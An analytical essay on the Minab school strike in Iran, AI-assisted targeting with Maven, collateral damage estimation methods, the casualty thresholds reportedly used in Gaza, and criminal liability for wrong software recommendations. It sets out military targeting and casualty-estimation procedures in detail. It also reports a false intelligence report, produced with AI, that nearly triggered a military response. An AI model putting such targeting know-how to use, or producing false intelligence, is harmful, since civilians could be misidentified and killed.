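The Shajareh Tayyebeh school stood on the same block as buildings of the naval arm of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, Iran's most powerful military force. Those buildings were lawful targets. The school's site had once belonged to the base. Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* describes satellite images from 2013 that show the school and the base in one compound, and images from 2016 that show a fence between them and a separate entrance to the school. The New York Times (2026) also dates the fence to between 2013 and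 2016. By 2018, according to the Los Angeles Times, brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground were visible in satellite images.

The school was easy to find without satellite imagery. The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* traced the school's online activity over several years. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, cites Reuters' reporting that the school also appeared in Iranian business listings.

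At least one American analyst noticed that the site had changed and noted this in 2019, but in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database. Straight Arrow News says the note recorded a school behind a fence, while the Los Angeles Times mentions only changes to the site, so it is unclear how explicit the warning was. Either way, the US military had reason to recheck the site for more than six years, but stored the note where targeting staff were unlikely to see it.

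The main database still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. According to a New York Times report summarised by Human Rights Watch (2026), officers at Central Command created the strike coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence service. Defense One (2026) lists the same agency's databases among the sources that Maven uses to identify potential targets. People involved in the inquiry told the Los Angeles Times that staff entered the site into Maven under its old classification, and that it emerged as a recommended target for the first day.

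In Wolf's terms, the legal qualification was sound, because a naval facility of the Revolutionary Guards is a military objective. The identification also seems to have been right, since the missiles hit the building on the list. The classification was wrong because it relied on an outdated label. In the 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, by contrast, the attackers mistook one building for another. More accurate missiles would not have prevented either error.

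### The checks before the first day

The Trump administration wanted the opening assault to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond, and the Revolutionary Guards' navy was high on Central Command's list. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. According to CSIS, this was ten times what was possible before Maven. Staff had selected many of these targets in advance, but the inquiry's officials said that the order for such a large assault left less time to finalise them.

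Central Command had warnings that its information was old. On 7 July CNN reported, citing three people familiar with the decisions, that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts on records that needed to be verified again. *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026) relays that much of the intelligence behind the opening targets, including the data on the base beside the school, was more than ten years old. Analysts had updated mobile and more threatening sites first and had not reached all the fixed ones. Actualno's *Ударът по училище в Иран със стотици убити деца* (2026), a Bulgarian summary of the CNN report, adds that a senior officer had to approve adding such a site to the strike list. Senior commanders gave their approval anyway. Two of the three sources said the commanders did so for "expediency" and that the decision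 contributed directly to the strike on the school.

No civilian-harm team reviewed the site. These teams are military staff who map where civilians are and propose less harmful options. Their reviews had become routine but were not mandatory, and the Pentagon had cut most of the staff. Commanders had chosen not to involve those who remained. The officials on the inquiry were not sure a review would have raised questions about the site.

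Reviewers normally check a planned target again 24 to 48 hours before the strike. Albergotti's sources said that if reviewers notice an anomaly, they can ask for software to compare satellite images pixel by pixel. It is unclear whether anyone asked for this at Minab. The procedure has a weakness because the software is good at detecting changes, but staff use it only after someone becomes suspicious. A reviewer who sees a building in a naval compound, and has a record that describes a naval compound, has little reason to ask for the comparison.

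### What is official and what has leaked

The US government has said very little officially. In March, Defense Secretary Hegseth announced an investigation by a general from outside Central Command and promised to share the truth "when we have it" (Fox News, *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school*, 2026). Central Command would not confirm that American forces had launched the missile. President Trump first suggested that Iran might be responsible. In July, he conceded that old intelligence or an American mistake was possible but doubted that any report could be conclusive.

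Almost everything else about the cause comes from anonymous officials. The New York Times reported on 11 March that a preliminary inquiry had found the United States responsible. The same day, a US official and a person familiar with the targeting confirmed to The Washington Post (2026) that the early evidence pointed to the US military. The fullest account is in the Los Angeles Times, and Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* attributes it to Bloomberg. The account's sources worked directly on the inquiry but said they could share only some of what they knew. They said the inquiry's report had been all but complete for several months and remained unpublished.

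The military's usual damage assessment also stopped early. *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (Cohen) reports that the military completed the first two stages within a week, but that nobody had ordered the third by early July. In that stage, Defense Intelligence Agency analysts normally examine all the relevant imagery and intelligence. One of Cohen's sources blamed "damage control" by Pentagon leaders. A US official replied that the separate investigation had replaced the third stage, because the investigator had to be independent of every agency with a role in the strike.

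The official had a point, since the Defense Intelligence Agency had supplied the outdated data. But an independent investigation is of limited use to staff who cannot read it. Cohen's sources said Central Command restricted the investigators' interviews to a few officers while other commanders were still ordering strikes on Iran.

Missile counts differ partly because sources counted different things. The Los Angeles Times reports that two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the school building and its grounds. Associated Press (2026), which reconstructed the attack from video, human rights reports and interviews, says only that at least one US missile hit the school. The Business Standard counts at least seven explosions across the whole cluster of buildings, along a line of about 325 metres. A Fox News photo caption mentions two reported strikes about 40 minutes apart. If both hit the school, investigators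 would also have to ask whether anyone could have called off the second.

The death tolls differ more:

| Who gives the figure | People killed | Children among them |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian state media | 182 | 168 |
| Iran's ambassador to the United Nations | At least 175 | Most |
| Amnesty International | 156 | 120 |
| Los Angeles Times | More than 150 | At least 123 |

The ambassador's figure appears in The Independent's *Old intelligence and AI?* (2026). Amnesty's figures match those Actualno attributes to the local prosecutor, so they may not be a separate count. Banafsheh Zand, an Iranian-American journalist, told Fox News in March that all the numbers came from the regime and that satellite images showed too few graves to match them. Human Rights Watch has since matched some names and ages on lists of the dead to those on body bags and coffins. There is now reasonable support for a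 toll of more than 150 dead, most of them children, but the higher Iranian figures are less certain.

Zand also said that the school served the children of Revolutionary Guard sailors and accused Iran of using civilians as shields. Iran has a duty to keep civilians away from military sites where feasible, and Amnesty has urged it to do so. But a school does not become a military objective because it is next to one or because of what its pupils' parents do, so the United States still had to verify that the building itself was a military objective.

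### The dispute over Maven

Officials on the inquiry said that some staff at Central Command relied too much on the AI in Maven and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. They could not explain where that expectation came from. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence of a fault in its software. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government was mainly responsible for the quality of the data. They added that users often come to understand such tools differently from how the contract describes them.

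These statements are compatible, because Maven could have worked as designed while its users relied on a check that it did not perform. The contract may settle Palantir's liability, but it does not excuse Central Command, which had to know what its software did not check and make sure that its staff knew too. The individual operator could not have taken this precaution either.

Albergotti's sources, former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign, blamed human analysts. They said the analysts had failed to recognise subtle changes in satellite images, or to find the school online and add it to the database. They thought AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake. According to Samaa TV, other officials told reporters in March that human error was a more likely cause than new technology.

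The later leaks revise part of that account. Albergotti published on 18 March, before the reports of the 2019 note and the bypassed alerts. At least one analyst had recognised the changes, so the failure lay at least partly in passing the information on. His sources are more convincing on what AI could have done. Software is well suited to comparing old and new images of a fixed building, and Palantir has since added a function to Maven that looks for inconsistencies in the intelligence behind a target. Software could have caught the error at the school, but nobody had set it to check.

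The reports from CNN and Bloomberg are harder to reconcile. If the target-development platform had already warned that records were old, it is odd that staff were waiting for Maven to flag them. Perhaps senior commanders approved old records in bulk, while the staff who worked with the resulting list assumed that someone had checked every entry. The warnings may also have been too general to cause alarm. An alert that a record is old could apply to hundreds of sites on the list, most of which were probably still military. The analyst's note gave a specific reason to doubt one compound, but it was in the wrong system.

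Everyone who describes the inquiry has an interest in who gets blamed. Palantir has a product to sell, military officials may prefer to blame software or political appointees, and defenders of AI would rather blame people. On the evidence so far, the false classification came from a neglected database, not from Maven, which helped move it onto a strike list faster than staff could examine it.

It is uncertain whether the school would have survived without Maven. If CSIS is right about the tenfold increase, US forces could previously have struck only about 100 targets on the first day. A Revolutionary Guards naval site might still have been among them, but staff would have had more time for each target.

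### Would another check have been feasible?

If an analyst needs 20 minutes to compare a recent image of a site with an old one and search for its address online, checking 1,000 targets would take about 333 hours, or one eight-hour day for 42 analysts. The real figure could be several times higher, since some images are ambiguous and some sites need an expert. Even so, the effort seems small compared with the benefit if the check keeps just one occupied school off the list.

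Commanders could answer that they had good reasons to hurry. Surprise was valuable, Iran could fire back, and mobile launchers were a more urgent danger than buildings. Updating the launchers' records first made military sense, because a recorded position can be out of date within an hour. Striking a naval building is also more useful on the first morning, before the people inside have left.

That argument is fair for the last few days before the war but weak for the preceding years. Albergotti's sources thought the compound had probably come from a list the United States had built up over decades. The United States also chose when to attack. Its staff could have re-examined fixed sites long before they risked losing surprise, and in the final days they could have postponed strikes on the doubtful ones. A target's military urgency is also a poor guide to where civilians are most at risk,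 so an old record of a building in a town may deserve checking before a newer record of a launcher in the desert.

The alerts make the defence harder still. A commander may reasonably rely on a record there is no reason to suspect, but once the system warns that the record needs verification, the commander knows that a check is missing. Adil Haque, a law professor at Rutgers, called the decision to go ahead "inexcusable", according to Common Dreams' *US Strike on Iranian School Came After Commanders 'Bypassed Warnings'*. A United Nations fact-finding mission concluded that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target. It also found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime.

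On the leaked facts, it is hard to see what military disadvantage could have justified skipping a second look at this building. The Pentagon may hold evidence that would support a different conclusion, such as how many records carried alerts or what checks staff made instead.

### Why several reviews can miss one error

Intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, weapons planners, lawyers and commanders normally review a target like the one at Minab. For that many reviews to make it almost impossible to approve a school by mistake, they must be independent, meaning that an error one reviewer misses is no more likely than any other to get past the next.

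Suppose each of three checks misses 10 per cent of the wrongly listed buildings. If the checks are independent, 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1 per cent, of those buildings get past all three. But if all three miss the same buildings, 10 per cent get through, a hundred times as many. Each check misses 10 per cent in both cases, so an armed force that tests the checks separately will not notice the difference.

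The overlap is likely to be partial. In a hypothetical case, 5 per cent of the wrongly listed buildings have a convincing false record that every reviewer relies on, and all three checks miss them all. Each check also independently misses about 5.3 per cent of the other wrongly listed buildings, so its overall miss rate is still 10 per cent. The table shows how many errors get past all three checks, and how many remain if the force adds a fourth check that also misses 10 per cent.

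| How far the misses overlap | Errors left after three checks | After a fourth check of the same record | After a fourth check from a fresh source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| Half of them | 5.0% | 5.0% | 0.5% |
| Completely | 10% | 10% | 1% |

When reviewers tend to miss the same errors, another reviewer with the same file catches almost none of those that remain. A reviewer who has a new photograph, or internet access and the street name, catches nine-tenths of them.

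At Minab, most of the reviewers could have done their own jobs properly and still approved the strike, because the record listed the school as a naval facility. A weapons planner would have chosen a weapon suited to destroying a naval facility. The no-strike list would have stopped them only if someone had added the school to it. Military experts told Albergotti that lawyers scrutinise the target list and that the site would have been removed if anyone had identified it as a school. But the legal review depended on the same record, and a lawyer who reads that a building belongs to the Revolutionary Guards' navy will correctly conclude that the law permits an attack on it.

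Each approval can also make the next reviewer more confident, although it adds no new evidence about the building. Maven's more than 150 inputs may have a similar effect. They appear to offer plenty of corroboration, but if five of them repeat one database entry, those five amount to a single piece of evidence. An operator would need to see where each input came from to know how many are independent.

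Errors can spread this way from a new document as easily as from an old one. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes an intelligence report that circulated across the US military during the war with Iran. It claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. The military began to plan a response, but the report was false, and someone had used AI in producing it. A new report lacks the old date that can arouse suspicion about an outdated record.

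### Legal justifications drafted by software

Software may now be entering the legal review as well. Noon Post's *How AI Is Powering U.S. Strikes on Iran* (2026) reported in March that the American system used automated reasoning to provide a "preliminary legal justification" for a strike. The Decoder attributed a similar claim to The Guardian. Both accounts may come from the same reporting, so they only weakly confirm each other, and neither establishes how often lawyers used such drafts or how much they changed them. There is no public evidence that software drafted the legal case for the attack at Minab.

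If the reports are right, practice has moved quickly since 2025, when Wolf saw few concrete signs that states intended to use AI for the legal qualification of targets. He expected that if they did, they would face the same questions about method, features and acceptable error that arise in classification. Mistakes in legal qualification could have larger consequences than mistakes in classification, because an error about which kinds of building are lawful targets can put every building of that kind on the target list instead of just one.

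A lawyer who spends ten minutes on each of 1,000 targets needs about 167 hours. A language model is attractive because it can write 1,000 competent paragraphs in far less time and may be more consistent than a tired lawyer on some points.

But a justification argues only for attacking, and a legal review should also look for reasons not to attack. From the Minab record, a model could have written that the building was a naval facility of the Revolutionary Guards, that it contributed effectively to military action, and that destroying it offered a definite military advantage. The legal reasoning would have been correct, so a lawyer who checked nothing else would have found nothing to change. The model could not have mentioned the analyst's note without access to the system that contained it.

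The same software would be more useful if it listed the facts on which a strike's legality depends, with the source and date of each. For the school at Minab, the first line might have been "naval facility, one database entry, more than ten years old". A lawyer would then have had reason to ask the analysts, before the launch, whether the building was still a naval facility.

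## What does a predicted casualty figure leave out?

At Minab, the US military misidentified the building. Even when staff identify a target correctly, they have to predict who else the strike will hurt, and the commander often sees that prediction as a single number. It is an estimate of how many civilians near the target one weapon's blast and fragments will hit. It leaves out people whose presence nobody knew about, people who die weeks later because a hospital has lost power, and the harm from every other strike that day. It also can't settle whether the expected harm is excessive, which is the legal question.

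### How staff reach the number

The American method, collateral damage estimation, has five levels in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), and the analyst stops at the first one that shows an acceptable risk. At level one, the analyst marks an area around the target wide enough to cover the effects of almost any non-nuclear weapon in the US arsenal, and looks for homes, schools and other civilian objects inside it. If there are any, the analyst shrinks the area by choosing a guided weapon, then a particular warhead and fuse, and then considering how well the neighbouring buildings would withstand the blast. A fuse that detonates the bomb underground, for example, makes it throw fragments over a smaller area.

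A target that passes at one of these four levels is rated "low" and usually gets no casualty figure, even though the risk may not be zero. At the first three levels, "low" means that a person standing unprotected at the edge of the area has less than a 10 per cent chance of a serious wound.

At level five, the analyst estimates casualties for each affected building:

casualties = (affected floor area in square feet ÷ 1,000) × people per 1,000 square feet × casualty factor

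The number of people comes from a regional table, with separate figures for day, night and special events. The casualty factor is either 1 or 0.25, depending mainly on how close the building is to the explosion.

In the invented port town, the block of flats beside the warehouse measures 100 feet by 50 and has four floors, for a total of 20,000 square feet. The weapon would affect 40 per cent of that, or 8,000 square feet. The table gives five people per 1,000 square feet at night and two by day. The block lies only in the outer half of the danger area, so the factor is 0.25. The estimate is therefore 8 × 5 × 0.25 = 10 casualties at night and 8 × 2 × 0.25 = 4 by day. These figures combine deaths and injuries. If one corner of the block reached into the inner half, the factor would be 1 and the estimates would rise to 40 and 16.

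Commanders have often had a cutoff value, the highest estimate they may accept without asking a superior. With a cutoff of five, the analyst would mark the warehouse "day attack only". Under the 2015 rules, if the estimate was above the cutoff at all hours, the decision went to the Secretary of Defense or the President, unless they had delegated it. Defense Daily reports that the Pentagon dropped the cutoff value from its doctrine in 2018. The rest of the method has changed less, and the Joint Targeting School's *Collateral Damage Estimation Qualification Course Syllabus* (2026) still has the same five levels, which students learn in five days.

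### Why "excessive" has no number

A predicted casualty figure supplies only part of what the proportionality rule requires, because the commander must also judge the military advantage. Sari describes the rule in *Indiscriminate attacks and the proportionality rule* as an absolute ceiling on expected civilian harm, but the treaty does not specify how high that ceiling is for any given target.

There are good reasons not to set a fixed rate for weighing civilian lives against military advantage. The two have no common unit, and the advantage changes with circumstances. Destroying a bridge may bring a large military advantage the night before an enemy offensive and almost none a week later. A fixed rate would also entitle armies to kill a set number of civilians for each type of target. Drawing on conversations with senior military legal advisers, Dorsey (2025) argues in *Proportionality under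 Pressure* that the judgement is intentionally difficult.

Lawyers judge whether an attack was proportionate by asking what a reasonable military commander would have decided. The committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia proposed this standard after observing that a human-rights lawyer and an experienced combat commander would probably weigh civilian lives and military advantage differently. The decision must be one that a competent, trained commander, acting in good faith on the information available at the time, could have reached. An honest but unreasonable belief is not enough. Two reasonable commanders may still disagree, so the standard works best in extreme cases, such as killing 50 civilians to destroy one lorry, which few would defend.

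An attack with a low predicted casualty figure can therefore be unlawful even when one with a higher figure is lawful. Commanders also have a separate duty to take feasible precautions. Ten casualties might be acceptable in a night attack on the enemy's main missile store, but if a daytime attack would achieve the same result with four, the commander should wait for morning.

### What the figure misses

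The estimate assumes that staff have identified the target correctly. In a footnote, the Joint Chiefs of Staff concede that most collateral damage incidents come from misidentified targets. Under their method, the analyst normally counts civilians inside the target only if the building has a known civilian use as well as a military one. If the database lists a school as a naval facility, the estimate would therefore leave out the pupils inside.

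The method also leaves out passing cars and pedestrians whose presence nobody can predict, weapons that malfunction, and secondary explosions. If the warehouse does hold missiles, a secondary explosion could be the greatest danger to the people in the flats. The Joint Chiefs of Staff warn commanders about these gaps and say that staff must never present the estimate as a precise "casualty count".

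The number of people in a building is often the weakest input to a casualty prediction. According to Firstpost's summary of a December 2024 New York Times investigation, the Israeli military in Gaza often relied on a "crude statistical model" based mainly on mobile-phone use, rather than on extensive surveillance of individual buildings. Human Rights Watch also describes a phone-tracking tool that the military used to monitor the evacuation of northern Gaza. But a senior Israeli military source told The Guardian that the military's measure of how many civilians had left a building was very accurate.

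If phone data show that three-quarters of a district's residents have left, a model may cut the estimate for a building with 40 residents to ten. That estimate may be right on average, but families who stay often gather in the sturdiest house, which could now have 60 people in it. A phone with a flat battery also looks the same in the data as a phone whose owner has left, and Gaza had very little electricity.

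Later harm is harder to count. In the 1991 Gulf War, coalition aircraft destroyed much of Iraq's electricity supply. Water-pumping and sewage plants failed, and disease spread, mostly among people who had been nowhere near an explosion. Chatham House's *Proportionality in the Conduct of Hostilities* (2018) counts damage to infrastructure that provides essential services among the harms of fighting in towns. Specialists using the American method can add estimates for some indirect effects, such as chemical clouds and floods from broken dams. But the formula does not count a patient whose ventilator stops when a substation burns. Lawyers disagree about how far along such a chain of events a commander must look, though many would include harm that was reasonably foreseeable. Deaths at a hospital are easy to foresee if the substation is the only one serving it.

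The military advantage weighed against civilian harm can be just as uncertain. No public evidence shows that an armed force uses software to score military advantage for the proportionality test, but operators can easily treat a target's rank or priority as such a score. Whatever the target's rank, an attack on his house gains nothing if he is not there. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) quotes an Israeli source who told +972 Magazine that the military had many times attacked a house when the target was not at home, so that "you killed a family for no reason".

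A commander should allow for that chance beforehand. On the invented list from earlier, 26 per cent of the people were civilians, so a listed man had a 74 per cent chance of being a fighter. If there is also a 70 per cent chance that he is at home when the bomb lands, the strike has about a 52 per cent chance of killing a fighter (0.74 × 0.7). His family may die whether or not the strike kills a fighter. If he is a civilian, his death belongs with theirs on the civilian side of the comparison.

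### A thousand strikes with two expected deaths each

An operator who sees "expected civilian deaths: 2" may reasonably think the figure is small. But an armed force that carries out 1,000 such strikes should expect 2,000 civilian deaths, even though the figure on screen for each strike is only two.

The total is also easier to predict than the result of any single strike. One bomb may kill nobody and the next may kill 12, but these errors largely cancel out if they are independent. With a standard deviation of four deaths per strike, the total would usually fall within about 250 of 2,000. Errors shared across strikes don't cancel out, so if every estimate uses the same phone-based model, and that model misses half of the people indoors, the expected total is about 4,000. Nobody could detect this error from a single strike, because four deaths instead of the predicted two could be chance.

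Some harm grows faster than the number of strikes. If strikes destroy a district's five wells one by one, the first loss is an inconvenience and the last leaves people without water, but an analyst who assesses each strike separately records one lost well each time. In *Protections against cumulative mental harm under international humanitarian law*, Diamond and van Benthem ask whether the law protects civilians from mental harm that builds up over many actions in an operation. Military advantage doesn't simply add up either. Killing one more junior fighter may matter little if the group replaces him in a week, or a great deal if his unit is about to collapse.

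The definition of a single attack determines whether anyone must weigh the 2,000 deaths together. Additional Protocol I defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary but doesn't specify where one attack ends and the next begins. According to *Reflections on “Incidental Harm”* (2018), lawyers agree that the unit to assess is neither a single strike nor a whole military campaign. Several states declared when they ratified the protocol that military advantage means the advantage from the attack as a whole, not from its isolated parts.

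It can be sensible to count the military advantage of the wider plan when judging a single strike. An army may bomb a coastal battery to make the enemy expect a landing there when the real one is elsewhere. The strike makes no sense on its own but may save the whole operation. However, a commander who counts the wider plan's advantage should also count its civilian harm.

Assessing strikes together can also conceal bad ones. If nine strikes kill no civilians and a tenth kills 30 for a trivial target, the average is three. According to an argument quoted in the legal journal Justice, attacking states generally prefer this approach because they can balance their more harmful attacks against the less harmful ones. Judging each strike separately exposes the tenth, but it allows the thousand small ones to pass without anyone considering the total.

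For that reason, a research project described on TREA proposes an additional test, "strategic proportionality", which would require the parties to a war to weigh cumulative civilian harm against clearly defined strategic objectives. Each attack would still be judged under the existing rule, so careful strikes could not excuse reckless ones. The existing rule might treat a coordinated opening assault as one attack, but it almost certainly would not treat months of strikes on individual fighters that way, and the new test would close that gap. It is not current law. The law on when states may go to war has its own proportionality requirement, but lawyers dispute whether it continues to apply once the fighting has begun.

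### Permitted casualty numbers in Gaza

The figures on how many civilian deaths Israeli officers could accept come from two investigations. +972 Magazine relied on six intelligence officers, while The New York Times, according to Gulf Daily News, interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials, including more than 25 who helped select targets.

| Target and period | Civilian deaths officers could reportedly risk | Reported by |
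|---|---|---|
| Low-ranking militants, before the war | None | +972 Magazine |
| Junior militants, first weeks of the war | Up to 15 or 20 | +972 Magazine |
| A wide range of targets, from 7 October 2023 | Up to 20 | The New York Times |
| Low-level targets, from November 2023 | Half the earlier number | The New York Times |
| A few strikes approved by the high command | As many as 100 | The New York Times |

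The AI Incident Database's copy of +972 Magazine's article includes the pre-war figure and the 15 or 20 deaths. Dawn, citing the same investigation, reports that an officer said of a strike aimed at a battalion commander on 2 December 2023 that they knew they would kill more than 100 civilians.

The two sets of figures agree closely, though the exact numbers still depend on the reporting. According to The Forward, the Israeli army told The New York Times that it had changed its rules of engagement but had consistently used lawful means and methods. The Forward also describes a Palestinian Islamic Jihad commander who escaped an attack in 2014 after warnings meant to protect civilians. In the later war, a strike without warning killed him and 20 members of his extended family, including a baby.

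Israel also briefly had a cumulative limit. Ynetnews reports that it was 500 a day and that Israeli military sources called it a precaution to limit the number of strikes. The legal scholar Michael Schmitt thought that mid-level officers might instead have read it as a quota of permissible deaths. The military then removed it, although it was the only reported restriction that applied to the total instead of to each strike. Airwars, a London-based monitor of civilian harm, documented 136 strikes that each killed at least 15 people, for a total of at least 2,040 deaths. That count does not show how many deaths the officers had predicted.

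A limit on predicted civilian deaths can be lawful. It can even be stricter than the law if officers need a superior's approval to exceed it. The danger is that they treat every strike below the limit as approved. An officer who is allowed to risk 20 civilian deaths to kill any junior militant still has to ask what killing this one would achieve, and for many junior militants it is hard to see how that could justify 20 deaths.

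### Waiting until the target is at home

The tool that the Israeli military reportedly calls "Where's Daddy?" affects the casualty calculation by influencing when and where the military strikes. The Conversation cites +972 Magazine's claim that the tool monitors people whom Lavender has marked and alerts the military when they return home, often to their families.

The military advantage of killing a fighter may be the same wherever he is, but the expected civilian deaths may be close to zero if he is driving alone and eight if he is asleep among relatives. The timing of an attack can therefore determine whether it is proportionate. Even if eight deaths were not excessive, Article 57 would require the attacker to choose the less harmful moment if feasible.

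An army could answer that home is sometimes the only place it can find a militant, especially if he otherwise stays in tunnels, and that he may kill its soldiers while it waits. This is a serious argument for striking an important commander at home when the army has long failed to locate him. It is a much weaker argument for a general policy of striking thousands of junior militants at home, because killing each of them brings less military advantage.

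The alert can also make the casualty estimate too low. A man tends to be at home in the evening, when his children are too. If the estimate uses the building's all-day average occupancy, strikes that follow the alert will hit houses with more people in them than estimated. Operators could, in principle, use the same tracking software to see when he is away from his family.

The IDF told The Guardian that it directs strikes only at military targets and operatives, in accordance with the rules of proportionality and precautions, and accused Hamas of placing fighters and military assets among civilians. In the same statement, quoted by SiliconANGLE (2024), it said that commanders assess proportionality before a strike using all the information available to them. That is the correct legal test, and whether the commanders met it depends on what they knew about each house. Hamas's conduct can make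 civilian deaths harder to avoid, but it does not remove Israel's duty to count them.

### Do better estimates help or replace judgement?

Dorsey argues that decision-support systems extend a habit that casualty cutoffs had already established. A commander who compares predicted civilian deaths with a cutoff may approve any attack that falls below it without thinking about that particular attack. She cites a +972 Magazine source who said that officers could accept 20 civilian deaths without special permission and that in practice "the principle of proportionality did not exist".

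Dorsey's evidence is mostly doctrine, legal scholarship and reports from Gaza, with no comparison of commanders who decide with and without software. The Gaza reports also suggest that senior officers, not a program, chose the number 20. The software's main contribution was probably to supply far more targets to which officers could apply it. Dorsey goes too far when she suggests that algorithmic systems cannot handle uncertainty, since a program can report a range of 0 to 30 deaths as easily as a single figure of 10. A hurried commander might not read the range, however.

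Better estimates could help in some cases. An analyst who knows that a block of flats empties by day, or that a delayed fuse would spare it, can suggest a less harmful attack to the commander. Dorsey accepts that such tools may protect civilians. Defense Daily reports a proposal to recalibrate the American method, which would correct it where it underestimates civilian casualties and free commanders from needless restraint where it overestimates them. Correcting overestimates could lead to more strikes, so a more accurate method would not necessarily mean fewer deaths.

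The evidence for this side is also incomplete. Weapons tests support the figures for blast and fragments, but they provide no evidence about who is inside a house. RUSI concludes that the military appears to have used AI in Gaza more for speed than for accuracy, although outsiders cannot fully check the reports without access to the systems. To check whether its estimates are accurate, an armed force would have to review a large sample of strikes with a predicted toll of two and count how many people died.

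## Who is legally responsible when a recommendation was wrong?

The state whose forces carried out the attack is usually responsible, and its use of software does not excuse it. Convicting the operator of a war crime is much harder, because the prosecution must normally prove that the operator knew the target was civilian or, on a wider reading of the law, consciously accepted the risk that it was. An operator who simply trusted the software may have done neither, although a military court could still punish them for neglecting a duty to check.

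### State breach, war crime and military offence

A state is legally responsible for everything its armed forces do, even when they disobey orders. Showing that the state breached international humanitarian law does not require proof that a particular person was at fault. For example, a state breaches its duty to verify targets if its staff skip a feasible check. It cannot excuse the breach by saying that the system recommended the target, because the system is its own equipment and its staff chose to rely on it. A state that commits a breach must make full reparation, which according to Human Rights Watch includes compensation and rehabilitation.

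Lawyers disagree about whether an honest and reasonable mistake can breach the rule of distinction. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis of the Minab strike, treats the rule as objective, so an attack on a school breaches it whatever the attackers believed. In the US view, attackers comply if they reasonably and in good faith believed the target was military. The disagreement matters little when staff skipped a feasible check, because skipping it is itself a breach.

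To convict an individual of a war crime, prosecutors must prove a serious violation and a guilty state of mind. The system's recommendation can therefore be a complete defense if it shows that the accused honestly believed the target was lawful. Military codes also punish carelessness, and a soldier charged with neglecting a duty can use the recommendation as a defense only if it was reasonable to rely on the system.

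A strike can therefore be a breach by the state and a disciplinary matter without being a war crime. In 2015 US aircraft repeatedly struck a Doctors Without Borders hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan. The US investigation found that some personnel had violated the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict, but it rejected the label "war crime" because nobody had intended to hit a hospital. The people involved received only minor disciplinary measures (Kumar, 2026, *Was the Attack on an Iranian Primary School a War Crime?*).

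### An approval that took 20 seconds

In the invented war with the coastal state, a US major has authority to order strikes on individuals. The software proposes a man as a target, listing him as a member of a missile crew with a score of 91. The major spends 20 seconds checking that his name, photograph and address match, and orders the strike. The man was an electrician who had bought a used phone from one of the crew. The file behind the score, two clicks away, contained a record of the sale, but she did not open it.

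The United States has breached the duty to verify, since opening the file was easily feasible. The major's own guilt depends on which definition of a war crime applies. The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, covers intentionally directing attacks against civilians. Unless another provision says otherwise, Article 30 requires intent and knowledge, so the accused must have meant to carry out the act and been aware of the relevant circumstances, which here include the man's civilian status. In a 2009 decision on charges against the Congolese politician Jean-Pierre Bemba, the court's judges held that the accused must have been close to certain of the result, so foreseeing that it may happen is not enough.

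The major thought the electrician was a soldier, so she did not know she was attacking a civilian. Article 32 allows a defence of mistake of fact when the mistake rules out the state of mind that the crime requires. Coco (2023) explains in *Exploring the Impact of Automation Bias and Complacency on Individual Criminal Responsibility* that the mistake must be honest but need not be reasonable. Judges may suspect that an absurd mistake is a lie, but a 20-second check suggests haste more than dishonesty. The defence would fail if she had mistaken the electrician for another civilian.

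She might instead have suspected the truth and left the file closed so she could deny knowing it. The legal scholar Tim McFarland has proposed treating such wilful blindness as knowledge. Coco found no International Criminal Court judgment that did so, and he thinks the intent to attack a civilian could still be missing.

If the strike also kills four of the electrician's neighbours, it may fall under a separate crime in the statute, which covers attacks that the accused knows will cause clearly excessive civilian harm. According to a footnote in the court's *Elements of Crimes*, the document that spells out each offence, the accused must actually have made that judgement about the harm. An operator who left the weighing to the software has not made it, so, oddly, she is harder to convict than one who weighed the harm, found it excessive and went ahead.

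Some courts accept a less demanding standard. Additional Protocol I makes it a grave breach, one of the most serious violations, to attack civilians "wilfully". The Red Cross's 1987 commentary on the protocol interprets "wilfully" to include recklessness, which it describes as accepting that a result may happen without being certain that it will. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia adopted the same interpretation in the Galić case. Ordinary negligence still does not meet this standard. Kumar notes that the US military interprets "willfully" more narrowly, to mean deliberately.

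A major who never considered that the software might be wrong was not reckless. If she had learned at a briefing that morning that one recommendation in ten was wrong, she would have known of a risk and accepted it. But every commander accepts some risk of error, so a court would also have to ask whether this risk was justified. Antonio Cassese, an Italian jurist whom Kumar quotes, wrote of a "high and unjustifiable risk". A 10 per cent risk is hard to justify if she could have checked the recommendation in two clicks, but easier to justify if the missile crew was about to fire.

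If the major approves 50 such recommendations in a shift, each with an independent 10 per cent chance that the target is a civilian, the chance that at least one is a civilian is 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or about 99.5 per cent. She can be almost certain that she will order an attack on a civilian that day, even though she believes each man is probably a soldier. This would probably not meet the Rome Statute's test, which depends on what she knew about the person attacked. It would be much better evidence of recklessness, particularly against whoever designed the procedure and knew its error rate.

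Her colonel had told the unit to spend no more than 20 seconds on each name. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, a military commander is liable if he knew or should have known that his forces were committing crimes and failed to take reasonable measures to prevent or punish them. This applies only if the major committed a crime, so a mistake that clears her would generally clear him of this charge too. Coco discusses a proposal by legal scholars Russell Buchan and Nicholas Tsagourias to hold commanders responsible for prohibited acts even when no subordinate is culpable. Courts have not adopted it. The colonel could still be directly guilty if he ordered the attacks with the necessary knowledge or, under the wider standard, recklessly.

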